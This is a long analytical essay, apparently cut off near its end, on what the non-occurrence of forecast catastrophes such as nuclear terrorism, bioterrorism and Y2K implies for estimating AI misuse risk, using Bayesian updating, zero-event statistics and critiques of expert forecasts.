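# What the non-occurrence of feared technological catastrophes tells us about AI misuse risk

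## What can the absence of a catastrophe be evidence of?

Experts have more than once forecast that a technology would cause a catastrophe within a few years, and the catastrophe has not happened. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that terrorists would "more likely than not" explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within a decade, and Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, still defended that judgement after the decade had ended. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports that experts surveyed by US senator Richard Lugar in 2005 put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50%. The attacks they had in mind included mass-casualty bioterrorism. In the late 1990s engineers and officials warned that computers that stored the year as two digits would read 2000 as 1900, and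 that essential services might fail together on 1 January.

Each of these is a non-event, meaning a catastrophe that informed people publicly expected but that did not occur in the period they named. There are now similar forecasts about AI misuse, meaning people deliberately using AI to cause harm. This excludes accidents and AI systems acting against their users' wishes. No AI-enabled biological attack has happened, which is why, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, smart people still cannot agree how worried to be. The older non-events and the quiet years since capable AI became widely available seem reassuring, but how much they should reassure us depends on why nothing happened.

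*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those already on record. Insurers can count the events on record, but there are none to count for catastrophes that have only been imagined. For these, the paper proposes repeated rounds in which some teams write detailed scenarios while insurers and risk analysts estimate the probability and losses of each.

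### Five explanations of a non-event

The simplest explanation is that the danger was always small and the forecasters misjudged it. On this explanation, the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet) was low, and if nothing important changes, the next decade should look like the last one. Allison gives the sceptic's best figure, which is that in the decade and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, falling tree limbs and other objects killed 100 times more Americans at home than terrorists did. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a death count from a period without a catastrophe understates any risk that consists mostly of rare catastrophes.

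Prevention may also have worked. Allison lists thousands of actions after 2004, including the removal of weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries. In a possible recent example for AI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had blocked efforts to use them for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026). If prevention is why no catastrophe occurred, the danger returns when the effort lapses or an adversary gets around it. Allison's 2004 estimate applied "absent significant additional preventive actions", which makes it a conditional forecast, one that holds only if people do or do not take stated actions. Once governments acted, a decade without a catastrophe no longer tested it directly. But almost any failed forecast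 can be defended this way, so the claim that prevention worked needs separate evidence that a particular measure stopped something that would otherwise have gone ahead.

The world may also have avoided catastrophe by luck, even though the hazard was as high as the forecasters feared. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) define a near miss as an event that has a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, does not. Their research separates near misses that people credit to good prevention from those they credit to luck. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, treats these as two ways of seeing the same event. It also reports that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. If luck is the explanation, that reaction is a mistake, because the coming years are as dangerous as the past ones were.

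A fourth possibility is that the conditions for a catastrophe were not yet in place. Allison argues that since 2001 terrorists have had more motive, more means and plenty of opportunity, but have mostly lacked the organisational skill to use them. Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), similarly concludes from the record of terrorists' chemical and biological weapons that the barriers to entry were too high. On this account the hazard was low for a reason that could disappear, and Allison expects that if terrorists gained the skill, the picture "could also change dramatically overnight". Twenty years without a catastrophe would then be little help in judging the risk.

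Finally, the event may have happened without anyone recognising it. Bergen notes that the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute and takes no side. If the virus did escape from a laboratory, many people have wrongly counted a catastrophe of modern biology as a natural one. That would have been an accident, not an attack, but the dispute shows that observers can fail for years to agree on the cause of a very large event. Smaller events can also be hard to classify. In 2006 and 2007, well within the five years of Lugar's survey, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs. The CIA officer who ran operations against the network told Bergen that the blasts killed people, not the chlorine. Whether the bombings count as the chemical attack the experts expected depends on how large an attack they meant. This explanation implies that the true hazard is higher than the record suggests, but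 only better detection could show by how much.

These explanations can all be true at once, and their relative importance can differ from one danger to another. A government may have stopped two plots, a third may have failed through incompetence, and the forecast may still have been too high.

### What a quiet decade is worth

Bayes's rule is the standard method for weighing such explanations against evidence. In its odds form it reads:

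**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

Odds of 3 to 1 mean that one hypothesis is three times as probable as the other. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Downey's *Absence of Evidence* illustrates this ratio with unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land, so if unicorns existed, there is perhaps a 99% chance that someone would have found one. Finding none therefore has a probability of 1% if they exist and 100% if they do not, a ratio of 100 to 1 against unicorns.

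Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of a catastrophe within ten years, a sceptic puts the chance at nearly zero, and a listener finds them equally credible. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is about 10 to 1 in the sceptic's favour, because the sceptic gave that outcome a probability of almost 100% and the forecaster gave it 10%. The listener's confidence in the forecaster should then fall from 50% to about 9%. It would fall much less if the forecaster had given a much lower chance of catastrophe.

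| Forecast for the decade | Probability of a quiet decade if the forecast was right | Likelihood ratio in favour of "nearly zero" | Confidence in the forecast, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 9% |
| 51% | 49% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 | 47% |
| 1% | 99% | 1.01 | 49.7% |

A quiet decade is strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain disaster and almost no evidence against a forecast of a 10% chance. Yet a 10% chance per decade of a catastrophe with millions of deaths would be one of the gravest risks any government faces. Many of the forecasts that matter for policy are in the lower rows, where ten quiet years barely change the estimate.

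The 51% row is Allison's estimate. He bet colleagues $51 against $49 on his forecast and lost. He defends the estimate by comparing it to a coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time. One toss that lands tails lets us conclude "very little", he argues, and showing the estimate wrong would take "a lifetime of successive decades". He is right that one decade without an attack does not refute him, but a listener can lower their confidence in a claim long before it is refuted. Allison made the same forecast again for the decade ending in 2024, which also passed without a nuclear attack. If his estimate is right, the probability of two such decades is 24%, and a listener who was initially 50% confident in it should now be 19% confident.

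The absence of a catastrophe cannot be evidence that a hidden danger exists. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then the attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", since it suggested a plot timed for later. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this argument in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The absence of sabotage was practically certain if there was no plot, and at most equally certain, probably less, if there was one, so it could not make a plot more likely. Someone who believes in a hidden danger can at most say that the quiet is neutral, because the plotters would surely have waited.

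A quiet decade is close to certain if the danger was always small, if prevention removed it, or if the conditions for it were missing. It is surprising only if luck explains it. Suppose someone gives each of these four explanations a 25% chance, and takes "luck" to mean that the real chance of catastrophe was 90%. (This leaves out the possibility that the event happened and nobody noticed, since the evidence itself would then be wrong.) By the same arithmetic as before, the quiet decade lowers luck to about 3% and raises the other three to about 32% each. This person can now be nearly sure that the danger was low in the past, but still gives almost two chances in three to explanations under which it could rise, because prevention might lapse or the missing conditions might arrive. Distinguishing those explanations from a danger that was always small takes evidence beyond the quiet years themselves,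 about who tried, how far they got and what stopped them.

Inferring future risk from a quiet past also requires an assumption about the hazard rate. If the rate is a constant *h* per year, the probability of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Allison credits the investor Warren Buffett with the point that small differences in *h* add up over time. The chance of no attack in 50 years is 0.5% if *h* is 10%, but 60.5% if *h* is 1%. If the rate changes from year to year, the probability of a quiet period is the product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…, with one term for each past year. This product has no term for next year, so a quiet record is evidence about next year only so far as next year resembles the past.

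The weight of a catastrophe's absence as evidence also depends on exposure, the number of real opportunities for the event. Exposure can be counted in years, attempts or capable people, but years are a poor unit. Ten years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence that causing one is hard if fifty competent groups had tried and failed, but if nobody had tried, it could still be easy.

### Four factors in a deliberate catastrophe

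For a deliberate catastrophe, a simple product makes exposure easier to examine:

**expected harm per year = people who could do it × share of them who try in a year × share of attempts that succeed × harm from each success**

The expected number of catastrophes per year is the number of people multiplied by the share who try and the share who succeed. For rare events, this is nearly the same as the hazard rate. Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, built a more detailed version for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His central estimates, which leave aside any help from future AI, are that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus and that each has a chance of between one in a hundred million and three in ten million of trying in a given year, depending on their training. He estimates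 that one attempt in five would start an epidemic, which might kill 2.5 million. The resulting chance is 0.15% a year, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

Dividing the 0.15% annual rate by the one-in-five success rate gives roughly one capable attempt every 130 years. If that is roughly right, the expected number of attempts since such engineering became possible is a small fraction of one, so the absence of an epidemic attack doesn't show whether an attempt would succeed. Righetti estimates that the 0.15% would rise to 1.0% if future AI systems gave many more people the necessary skills and also helped with planning. Over ten years, the chance of an attack would be about 1.5% at the lower rate and 10% at the higher. A decade without an attack would therefore be nearly as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

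The factors need not be independent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because someone able to release a plague is probably disciplined, highly trained and has a lot to lose. If AI gives that ability to people without those traits, both the number of people able to release a plague and the share of them who would try will rise. Righetti, by contrast, gives trained biologists the highest rate of attempts. The two views are compatible if trained people less often want to kill but, when they do, more often choose the method they know. They still lead to different expectations about what happens when the skill spreads. Amodei says the best objection to his worry is that violent people may not take up a slow and difficult method even with help, but he considers this "very flimsy protection".

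*Rare Events* (2009), a study by the JASON group of scientists for the US Department of Defense, concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has never occurred. But it also observed that any such event follows a chain of individually likelier developments that create the intent, capability and opportunity for it, and recommended work on "smaller, well-defined, testable pieces". Splitting the problem up this way is practical because people can count attempts, arrests and failures even when there have been no catastrophes.

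### The year 2000 problem as an accident

The year 2000 problem fits this product badly because it was an accident, so the number of people who could cause harm and the share who would try have no counterpart in it. The episode tested how much harm follows once a widespread fault takes effect, and how well experts judge that in advance.

The Y2K bug also had a fixed date, 1 January 2000, when a very large number of the world's vulnerable systems met the dangerous condition at about the same time. The exposure was therefore large and certain, whereas a year without terrorism may involve no exposure at all. Repaired programs also stayed repaired, because the bug could not adapt to the repairs. Human adversaries, as JASON stresses, do adapt to the plans against them, so a defence that has worked for ten years against nuclear smugglers or would-be poisoners may still fail.

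US Air Force managers quoted in a National Academies study saw more of a connection. They described their year 2000 work as more about managing risk than fixing things, and linked it to the later defence of information systems against deliberate attack. Their claim is about habits of preparation that an organisation can carry over from accidents to attacks. The year 2000 could not have shown them how many people would attack or how often they would succeed.

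## How far does a run of quiet years lower the estimated risk?

A run of years without a catastrophe limits how high the risk can plausibly have been, and the limit falls as the run gets longer, though the estimated risk never reaches zero. The calculation is simple if the hazard rate is constant, as almost every commonly used method assumes.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event happens at a constant average rate of *r* per year. Cut a period of *t* years into *n* short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about *rt*/*n*, so the chance that all *n* slices pass quietly is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get thinner, this expression approaches

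**probability of no event in *t* years = e^(−*rt*)**

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of one event per century, 25 quiet years have a probability of e^(−0.25), or 78%, and 81 quiet years have a probability of 44%.

The same formula can put an upper limit on an unknown rate. By convention, we rule out any rate that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing so quiet a record. Setting e^(−*rt*) equal to 0.05 gives *rt* = 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*t*. This is the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials with no event, the 95% upper limit on the chance per trial is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). By this rule, a surgeon who has done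 100 operations without a particular disaster still cannot rule out a risk of almost 3% per operation.

Eypasch and colleagues give the rule of three only for more than 30 trials, because the approximation is poor for short records. For shorter records, it is better to solve (1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.05 exactly, where *h* is the chance of a catastrophe per year and *n* is the number of years.

| Quiet years | Roughly the time since | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper limit on the annual chance | Annual chance at which the quiet record was an even bet |
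| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | capable AI became widely available | 75% | 53% | 16% |
| 25 | the attacks of September 2001 | 12% | 11% | 2.7% |
| 81 | the first use of nuclear weapons | 3.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% |

Each limit is the highest annual chance that the quiet years fail to exclude, not an estimate of the risk. The 53% limit for AI-enabled catastrophe means only that four years are too few to exclude even very high rates. It would take about 300 quiet years to lower the limit to 1%, and about 2,000 to lower it to 0.15%, Righetti's central estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic attack. Allison's 51% chance of nuclear terrorism per decade is equivalent to 6.9% a year. This is below the limit from 25 quiet years and above the limit from 81, so the record excludes his estimate if the count begins early enough to cover 81 years, but not if it covers only 25.

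Combining upper limits also overstates the risk. Suppose two unrelated dangers have each been quiet for 25 years. The rule of three gives each a limit of 12% a year, and adding the limits gives 24%. But applying the rule to the pair, which has also been quiet for 25 years, gives a limit of 12% for the chance of either event. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounding of pessimism among the rule's main shortcomings. Multiplying upper limits for the number of capable people, the share who try and the share who succeed would inflate the estimate in the same way.

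*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that deliberately cautious limits may backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. For instance, if a government ranked dangers by their upper limits, the newest danger would tend to come first simply because it had the shortest record. The paper advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means using all the available information about a danger and carrying the full range of uncertainty through to the decision.

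### Laplace's rule of succession

Decision-makers usually want a best estimate as well as a limit. The best-known way to get one from a record with no events is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to ask how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. If an event has happened *S* times in *T* trials, the rule gives its chance on the next trial as (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2). With no events this is 1/(*T* + 2), so the estimated annual chance is 17% after four quiet years, 3.7% after 25 and 1.2% after 81.

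The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Updating on the record and averaging over the possible values gives the formula. The result equals the success rate in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and the imaginary success keeps the estimate above zero.

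When the record is a stretch of time, however, the estimate depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* with two imaginary seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10 in 21, or 48%. Dividing the decade into still shorter trials moves the estimate towards 50%. The two unknowingly started from different beliefs. Before any observations, Ada's method implied a probability of 1/2 for an earthquake-free decade, while Byron's implied 1/11.

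The answer also depends on the starting date. Counting the years without nuclear terrorism from 1945 gives an annual chance of 1.2%. Counting only from 2001, when it became clear that some terrorist groups wanted to kill on a very large scale, gives 3.7%. Starting in antiquity would push the chance almost to zero, but only by assuming that the danger was as great then as it is now, a problem that Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) discusses. Sevilla and Erdil add that if a count starts at the first recorded event, that event should not be treated as evidence of how often such events happen, because the choice of date guaranteed its inclusion. This applies to counts that start from 11 September 2001.

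Laplace's rule also gives far too high a risk at the start. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when researchers would build artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He dates the start of the effort to 1956. Applied from that year, the rule would have given the field's founders a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Similarly, before the first quiet year, the rule puts the chance of a catastrophe in that year at 50%.

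### Repairing the starting point

All these defects come from the belief that the calculation starts with, which statisticians call the prior. One repair is to put the prior on the rate per year instead of the chance per trial. The convenient choice is a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers that stays in the same family after an update. It behaves like a record of *a* imaginary events in *b* imaginary years, so the starting estimate of the rate is *a*/*b*. After *t* quiet years it becomes

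**estimated rate = *a* / (*b* + *t*)**

If someone's starting belief is equivalent to having seen one event in 100 years, 25 quiet years lower their estimated annual risk from 1% to 1/125, or 0.8%. Counting in months gives the same answer, because the starting belief becomes one event in 1,200 months. The size of the drop also depends on how firmly they hold their initial estimate. A tenth of an event in ten years also gives a starting rate of 1%, but it represents much less imaginary evidence, so 25 quiet years lower the estimate to 0.1/35, or about 0.3%.

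Sevilla and Erdil wanted a rule that needs no such judgement. They looked for a prior that stays the same when the unit changes from years to months, and found that only one proportional to 1/*r* does. This works if the record contains at least one event. If it contains none, the calculation breaks down and gives a probability of 100% that the event will not happen, however far ahead one looks. They therefore add one imaginary event, which gives the same result as Laplace's rule with infinitely thin slices of time:

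**probability of no event in the next *s* years = 1 / (1 + *s*/*t*)**

After 25 quiet years, the gamma calculation with one imaginary event in zero imaginary years gives a 29% chance (1 − 1/1.4) of an event in the next ten. The rule of three comes from the same curve of possible rates, which after *t* quiet years has an average of 1/*t* and a 95% point of 3/*t*.

After a quiet record of any length, the time-invariant rule gives a 50% chance of an event within a further period of the same length, so four quiet years imply a 50% chance of catastrophe in the next four. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait, because its imaginary event makes low rates artificially unlikely.

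Davidson's repair is to choose the starting point from common sense and from comparable past cases, and he calls the result a semi-informative prior. The user sets a starting date, the definition of a trial, the chance of success on the first trial (1/*N*) and a number of imaginary successes (*v*). After *n* failures, the chance on the next trial is

**1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)**

In Epoch AI's worked example, the first-trial chance is 1/100. With one imaginary success, 100 failures lower the estimate to 1/200. With ten, which represent a much firmer starting belief, the same failures lower it only to 1/110. The formula is the gamma calculation in different notation. Davidson adds a way to find *N*. In an example with invented numbers, he supposes that a quarter of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years of effort, which implies a first-year chance of about 1/61. Because the estimate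 is tied to a long period, switching from years to months would barely change the result. He admits that the arguments behind his own choices for artificial general intelligence are fairly weak, and an analyst studying a catastrophe with few comparable cases would be no better off.

With one imaginary event, the method gives these annual estimates:

| Starting estimate | After 4 quiet years | After 25 | After 81 |
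| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 0.80% | 0.55% |
| 0.1% | 0.100% | 0.098% | 0.093% |

Two people who start with risk estimates of 10% and 1% differ by a factor of ten, but after 81 quiet years their estimates differ only by a factor of two. An estimate that starts at 0.1% barely changes.

### Years and attempts

Suppose that in 25 quiet years ten groups tried to cause a particular catastrophe, and all ten failed. Counting years gives a 95% upper limit of 11% on the annual chance of the catastrophe. Counting attempts gives a 95% upper limit of 26% on the chance that an attempt succeeds, because ten failures in a row would have a 5% probability at that rate. If groups keep making 0.4 attempts a year, the two methods nearly agree, since 0.4 × 26% is a little over 10% a year.

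The methods give different results when the pace of attempts changes. If groups began to make four attempts a year, the limit based on attempts would allow a 70% chance of at least one success each year, while the count of years would still give 11%.

Failed attempts count as separate trials only if they are independent and resemble future attempts. If ten groups failed and all lacked the same skill, their failures are evidence about groups without that skill but provide little evidence about a group that has it.

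The choice of what counts as a trial can matter a lot when effort grows quickly. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 was 4% when he counted each calendar year as a trial, 8% when he counted each 1% increase in researchers' total years of work, and 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. The record of failure was the same in all three cases, but the last two estimates were higher because he expected research and computing to grow fast, which put many more trials into the coming years than counting calendar years would.

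### Learning about large events from small ones

Even if a type of catastrophe has never happened, smaller events of the same kind may have. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that there is little data on nuclear terrorism but a great deal on terrorism in general. Seismologists and insurers have long used frequent small events to estimate how often large ones occur. They measure how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger, and extend that pattern beyond the largest event on record.

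Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this approach to estimate how likely it had been that at least one attack as large as those of 11 September 2001 would occur worldwide between 1968 and 2007. Their database held 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks, of which 994 killed ten or more people. Among those 994, the share that killed at least *x* people was close to (*x*/10)^(−1.4), a power law in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks about 25 times rarer.

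The simplest version of the calculation starts with the death toll of the attack on New York, which was 2,749 by their count, or about 275 times the threshold of ten. Raising 275 to the power −1.4 gives about 1 in 2,600, and multiplying that by 994 gives 0.38 expected attacks of that size. The no-event formula then gives a 32% chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.38)).

The full method allows for uncertainty about the curve. Clauset and Woodard removed the 9/11 attack from the data so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. They then drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, fitted the curve again and recalculated the chance of an attack at least that large. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves that fit the data about as well, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, both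 of which fall faster than a power law at very large sizes. Their estimates run from 11% to 35%, and they concluded that the size of the attack was not a statistical outlier.

The journal printed six comments by other researchers, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The main objection was that very few attacks provide evidence about the largest ones. Reich and Porter (2013) used a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, and raised the threshold at which an attack counts as extreme. Their results appear below with Clauset and Woodard's.

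| Curve | Attacks it rests on | Estimated chance, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 994 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen afresh for each sample | varies | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 994 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 994 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Generalised Pareto, over 10 deaths | 853 | 9% | 3–18% |
| Generalised Pareto, over 50 deaths | 102 | 1% | 0–7% |
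| Generalised Pareto, over 100 deaths | 33 | about 0% | 0–0.2% |

Reich and Porter defend the higher thresholds with a comparison to rainfall. In the southern United States, most heavy rain comes from thunderstorms but the extremes come mostly from tropical storms, so thunderstorm data may not be a good guide to the extremes. They likewise doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 11 September.

Mohler (2013) found a similar problem in attacks with explosives, which Clauset and Woodard had given the highest chance of such a toll of any weapon type, 37%. A single power law fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings badly. When Mohler fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest, the estimate fell to about 4%, though he acknowledged that the sample might be too small. He also noted that the original power law implies a 5% chance that the deadliest attack of the period would kill about 12,000 people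 or more, and asked whether knives or guns could ever do that.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the margins of error on artificial data with known answers. The method worked roughly as intended in four of six set-ups. In the other two, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that the power law is the only one of these curves for which researchers have published a mechanism that could produce it. They added that a flexible curve with a high threshold risks fitting chance features of a few dozen events. That is a fair criticism of the near-zero estimate, which is based on 33 attacks, but it doesn't make the range of 11% to 35% reliable. Apart from 11 September, the deadliest attack in the database killed about 500 people. Every estimate therefore depends on the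 shape of a curve where there are no other data, and the chance could have been anywhere from close to zero to about a third.

The difficulty grows with the size of the catastrophe. Extended to an attack that kills a million people, the same power law gives a chance of about one in 10,000 over 40 years. That estimate reflects attacks with bombs, guns and fires, and a disease that spreads from person to person might follow a very different pattern. Clauset and Woodard estimated the risk from chemical and biological weapons separately, and put the chance of an attack the size of 11 September at 2.3% over the period, with an interval from zero to 8.5%. Chemical and biological attacks were rare at every size, so this estimate rests on very little data.

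Small events are also an incomplete measure of exposure. Gill (2013) points out that terrorism databases contain mostly attacks that took place. Groups cancel or change their plans, and governments sometimes have reasons not to report the plots they stop. Clauset and Woodard accept that their figures therefore depend on past prevention efforts and would not apply if those efforts lapsed.

### When the hazard changes

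The rule of three, Laplace's rule and its modified versions all assume a constant hazard. Clauset and Woodard likewise assume that the process behind terrorist attacks is roughly stable, which they call a strong assumption.

The number of deadly attacks in their database rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their forecast of the chance of another attack the size of 11 September between 2012 and 2021 depended mainly on how many attacks they expected. The chance was 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. Gill argues that 40 years is too long to treat terrorism as one stable process, since it declined sharply in Western Europe while becoming common in places where it had been rare.

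White (2013) gives an example of a quiet record that misled. By 1864, 75 years after the first US president took office, none had been assassinated, so a forecaster relying only on that record would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. Three of the ten presidents who held office between 1865 and 1901 were assassinated. The rule of three, applied in 1864, would have put the upper limit on the annual risk at 4%, but the actual frequency over the next 37 years was 8% a year. A forecaster in 1902 relying on the previous 40 years would have expected five assassinations in the twentieth century, and there was one.

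A hazard that rises steadily is harder to detect than one that jumps, because the early years are likely to be quiet whatever comes later. For example, if the rate starts at 0.1% a year and grows by a fifth every year, perhaps because more people gain the necessary skill, the first few years will probably look the same as they would if the rate stayed at 0.1%.

| | Rate constant at 0.1% a year | Rate starting at 0.1% and growing 20% a year |
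| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of 25 quiet years | 98% | 62% |
| Chance of an event in year 26 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Chance of an event in years 26 to 35 | 1% | 92% |

An analyst who saw only the 25 quiet years and used the time-invariant rule would put the chance of an event in the next ten years at 29%. That estimate is far too high if the rate is constant and far too low if it is growing. The quiet years barely help to decide which is true, because they are only 1.6 times as likely under the constant rate as under the growing one.

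## Why has no terrorist set off a nuclear bomb?

Nuclear terrorism has the most explicit forecasts of the three historical cases. Several well-informed people gave a probability and a date, and all those dates have passed without a terrorist exploding a nuclear bomb.

### The forecasts and their terms

People have feared nuclear terrorism since the bomb was invented. In 1946 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped to build it, said that three or four men could destroy New York if they smuggled in the parts. John Mueller, a political scientist and the most vocal sceptic about nuclear terrorism, recalls this in a chapter published by the Cato Institute. He also quotes Graham Allison, who warned in 1995 that without a determined programme of action there was "every reason to anticipate acts of nuclear terrorism against American targets" before the decade ended.

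Allison's better-known forecast, from 2004, exists in several versions. According to Mueller's quotation from the book, an attack "on America" within a decade was more likely than not on the current path. In a 2008 Washington Times article, *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, Allison described the target as one of the world's great cities, gave the date as 2014, and made the forecast conditional on governments staying "on autopilot". By 2018 Allison was describing it as a forecast of a bomb "somewhere in the world". The version about America is the stronger claim, because it implies an even higher chance of an attack somewhere in the world.

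*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the views of 85 of the 132 experts who were sent questions. Lugar asked them for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. The average answer was 29.2% and the median 20%. The question covered attacks on any country by any attacker, including governments, though 79% of the experts thought terrorists were more likely to be responsible. Some later writers have misreported the question. For example, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a 2005 paper by Edieal Pinker that gives 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States.

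Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) found that most documents citing the survey ignore this warning. Lugar had picked people whose opinions he valued, and none of them thought their own country spent too much on preventing proliferation. Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question said 100%, and their answers account for about five percentage points of the 29.2% average. Booker and colleagues also found a suspicious cluster of answers between 50% and 59%, probably because many experts wrote 50%, which people often do when they have no idea.

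The widely quoted 50% chance of some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years is weaker still, because Lugar never asked respondents for it. He inferred it from their answers about the four kinds of attack, and Booker and colleagues could not reproduce it from the averages or medians. Combining the four median answers as if the risks were independent gives 48%, but Lugar wrote that they are not independent.

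In 2006 Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, published a mathematical model that gave a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over a decade. Allison pointed out in 2008 that this was "identical" to the survey's average. The match is weak support for either figure, because the experts surveyed were also counting attacks by governments and Bunn had chosen his inputs by judgement.

The highest estimate came from Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, who told Congress in March 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, or possibly 10%. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear policy analyst, replied on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years. He would have put the annual chance about ten times lower.

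In a 2018 article, Allison put the odds of a successful attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 at "51 percent or higher".

| Forecast | Event | Period | Chance given | Probability of a quiet period if the forecast was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allison, 2004 | Terrorists explode a nuclear bomb | to the end of 2014 | 51% (his betting odds) | 49% |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Nuclear explosion in an attack by anyone | 10 years | 29.2% on average | 71% |
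| Bunn, 2006 | Nuclear terrorism | 10 years | 29% | 71% |
| Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear explosion | 1 year | 20%, or possibly 10% | 80–90% |
| Allison, 2018 | Terrorists explode a nuclear bomb | to the end of 2024 | at least 51% | at most 49% |

None of these forecasts alone made a period without an attack very surprising, but as a group the forecasters expected an attack far sooner than the record supports.

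### Allison's coin after two tosses

If Allison's estimate of a 51% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack per decade was right for both of the past two decades, the chance of no attack in either was 24%. If the chance of an attack was only 2% per decade, the chance of no attack was 96%, or four times as high. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore now give Allison's a probability of about 20%.

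It would take five decades without an attack to reject Allison's estimate of a 51% chance per decade at the usual 5% level, so he is nearly right that refuting him would take a lifetime. But each decade without an attack roughly halves the odds on his estimate relative to a rival estimate near zero. Someone who began with even odds between the two would give his only about a 3% chance after five decades.

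The same two decades are much weaker evidence against a middle estimate. If we apply Bunn's 29% to each decade, the probability of no nuclear attack in either was 50%, and the record favours the 2% estimate by a ratio of only 1.9. Someone who started out thinking the 51%, 29% and 2% estimates equally likely should now give them probabilities of about 14%, 30% and 56%. The record favours the lowest estimate, but there is still a substantial chance that the risk is one any government would want to reduce.

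The book's 2004 forecast was conditional, and governments then took preventive action, so the absence of an attack doesn't prove the forecast wrong. That defense doesn't apply to his bets, which as he describes them were simply that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen before 31 December 2014, whatever governments did.

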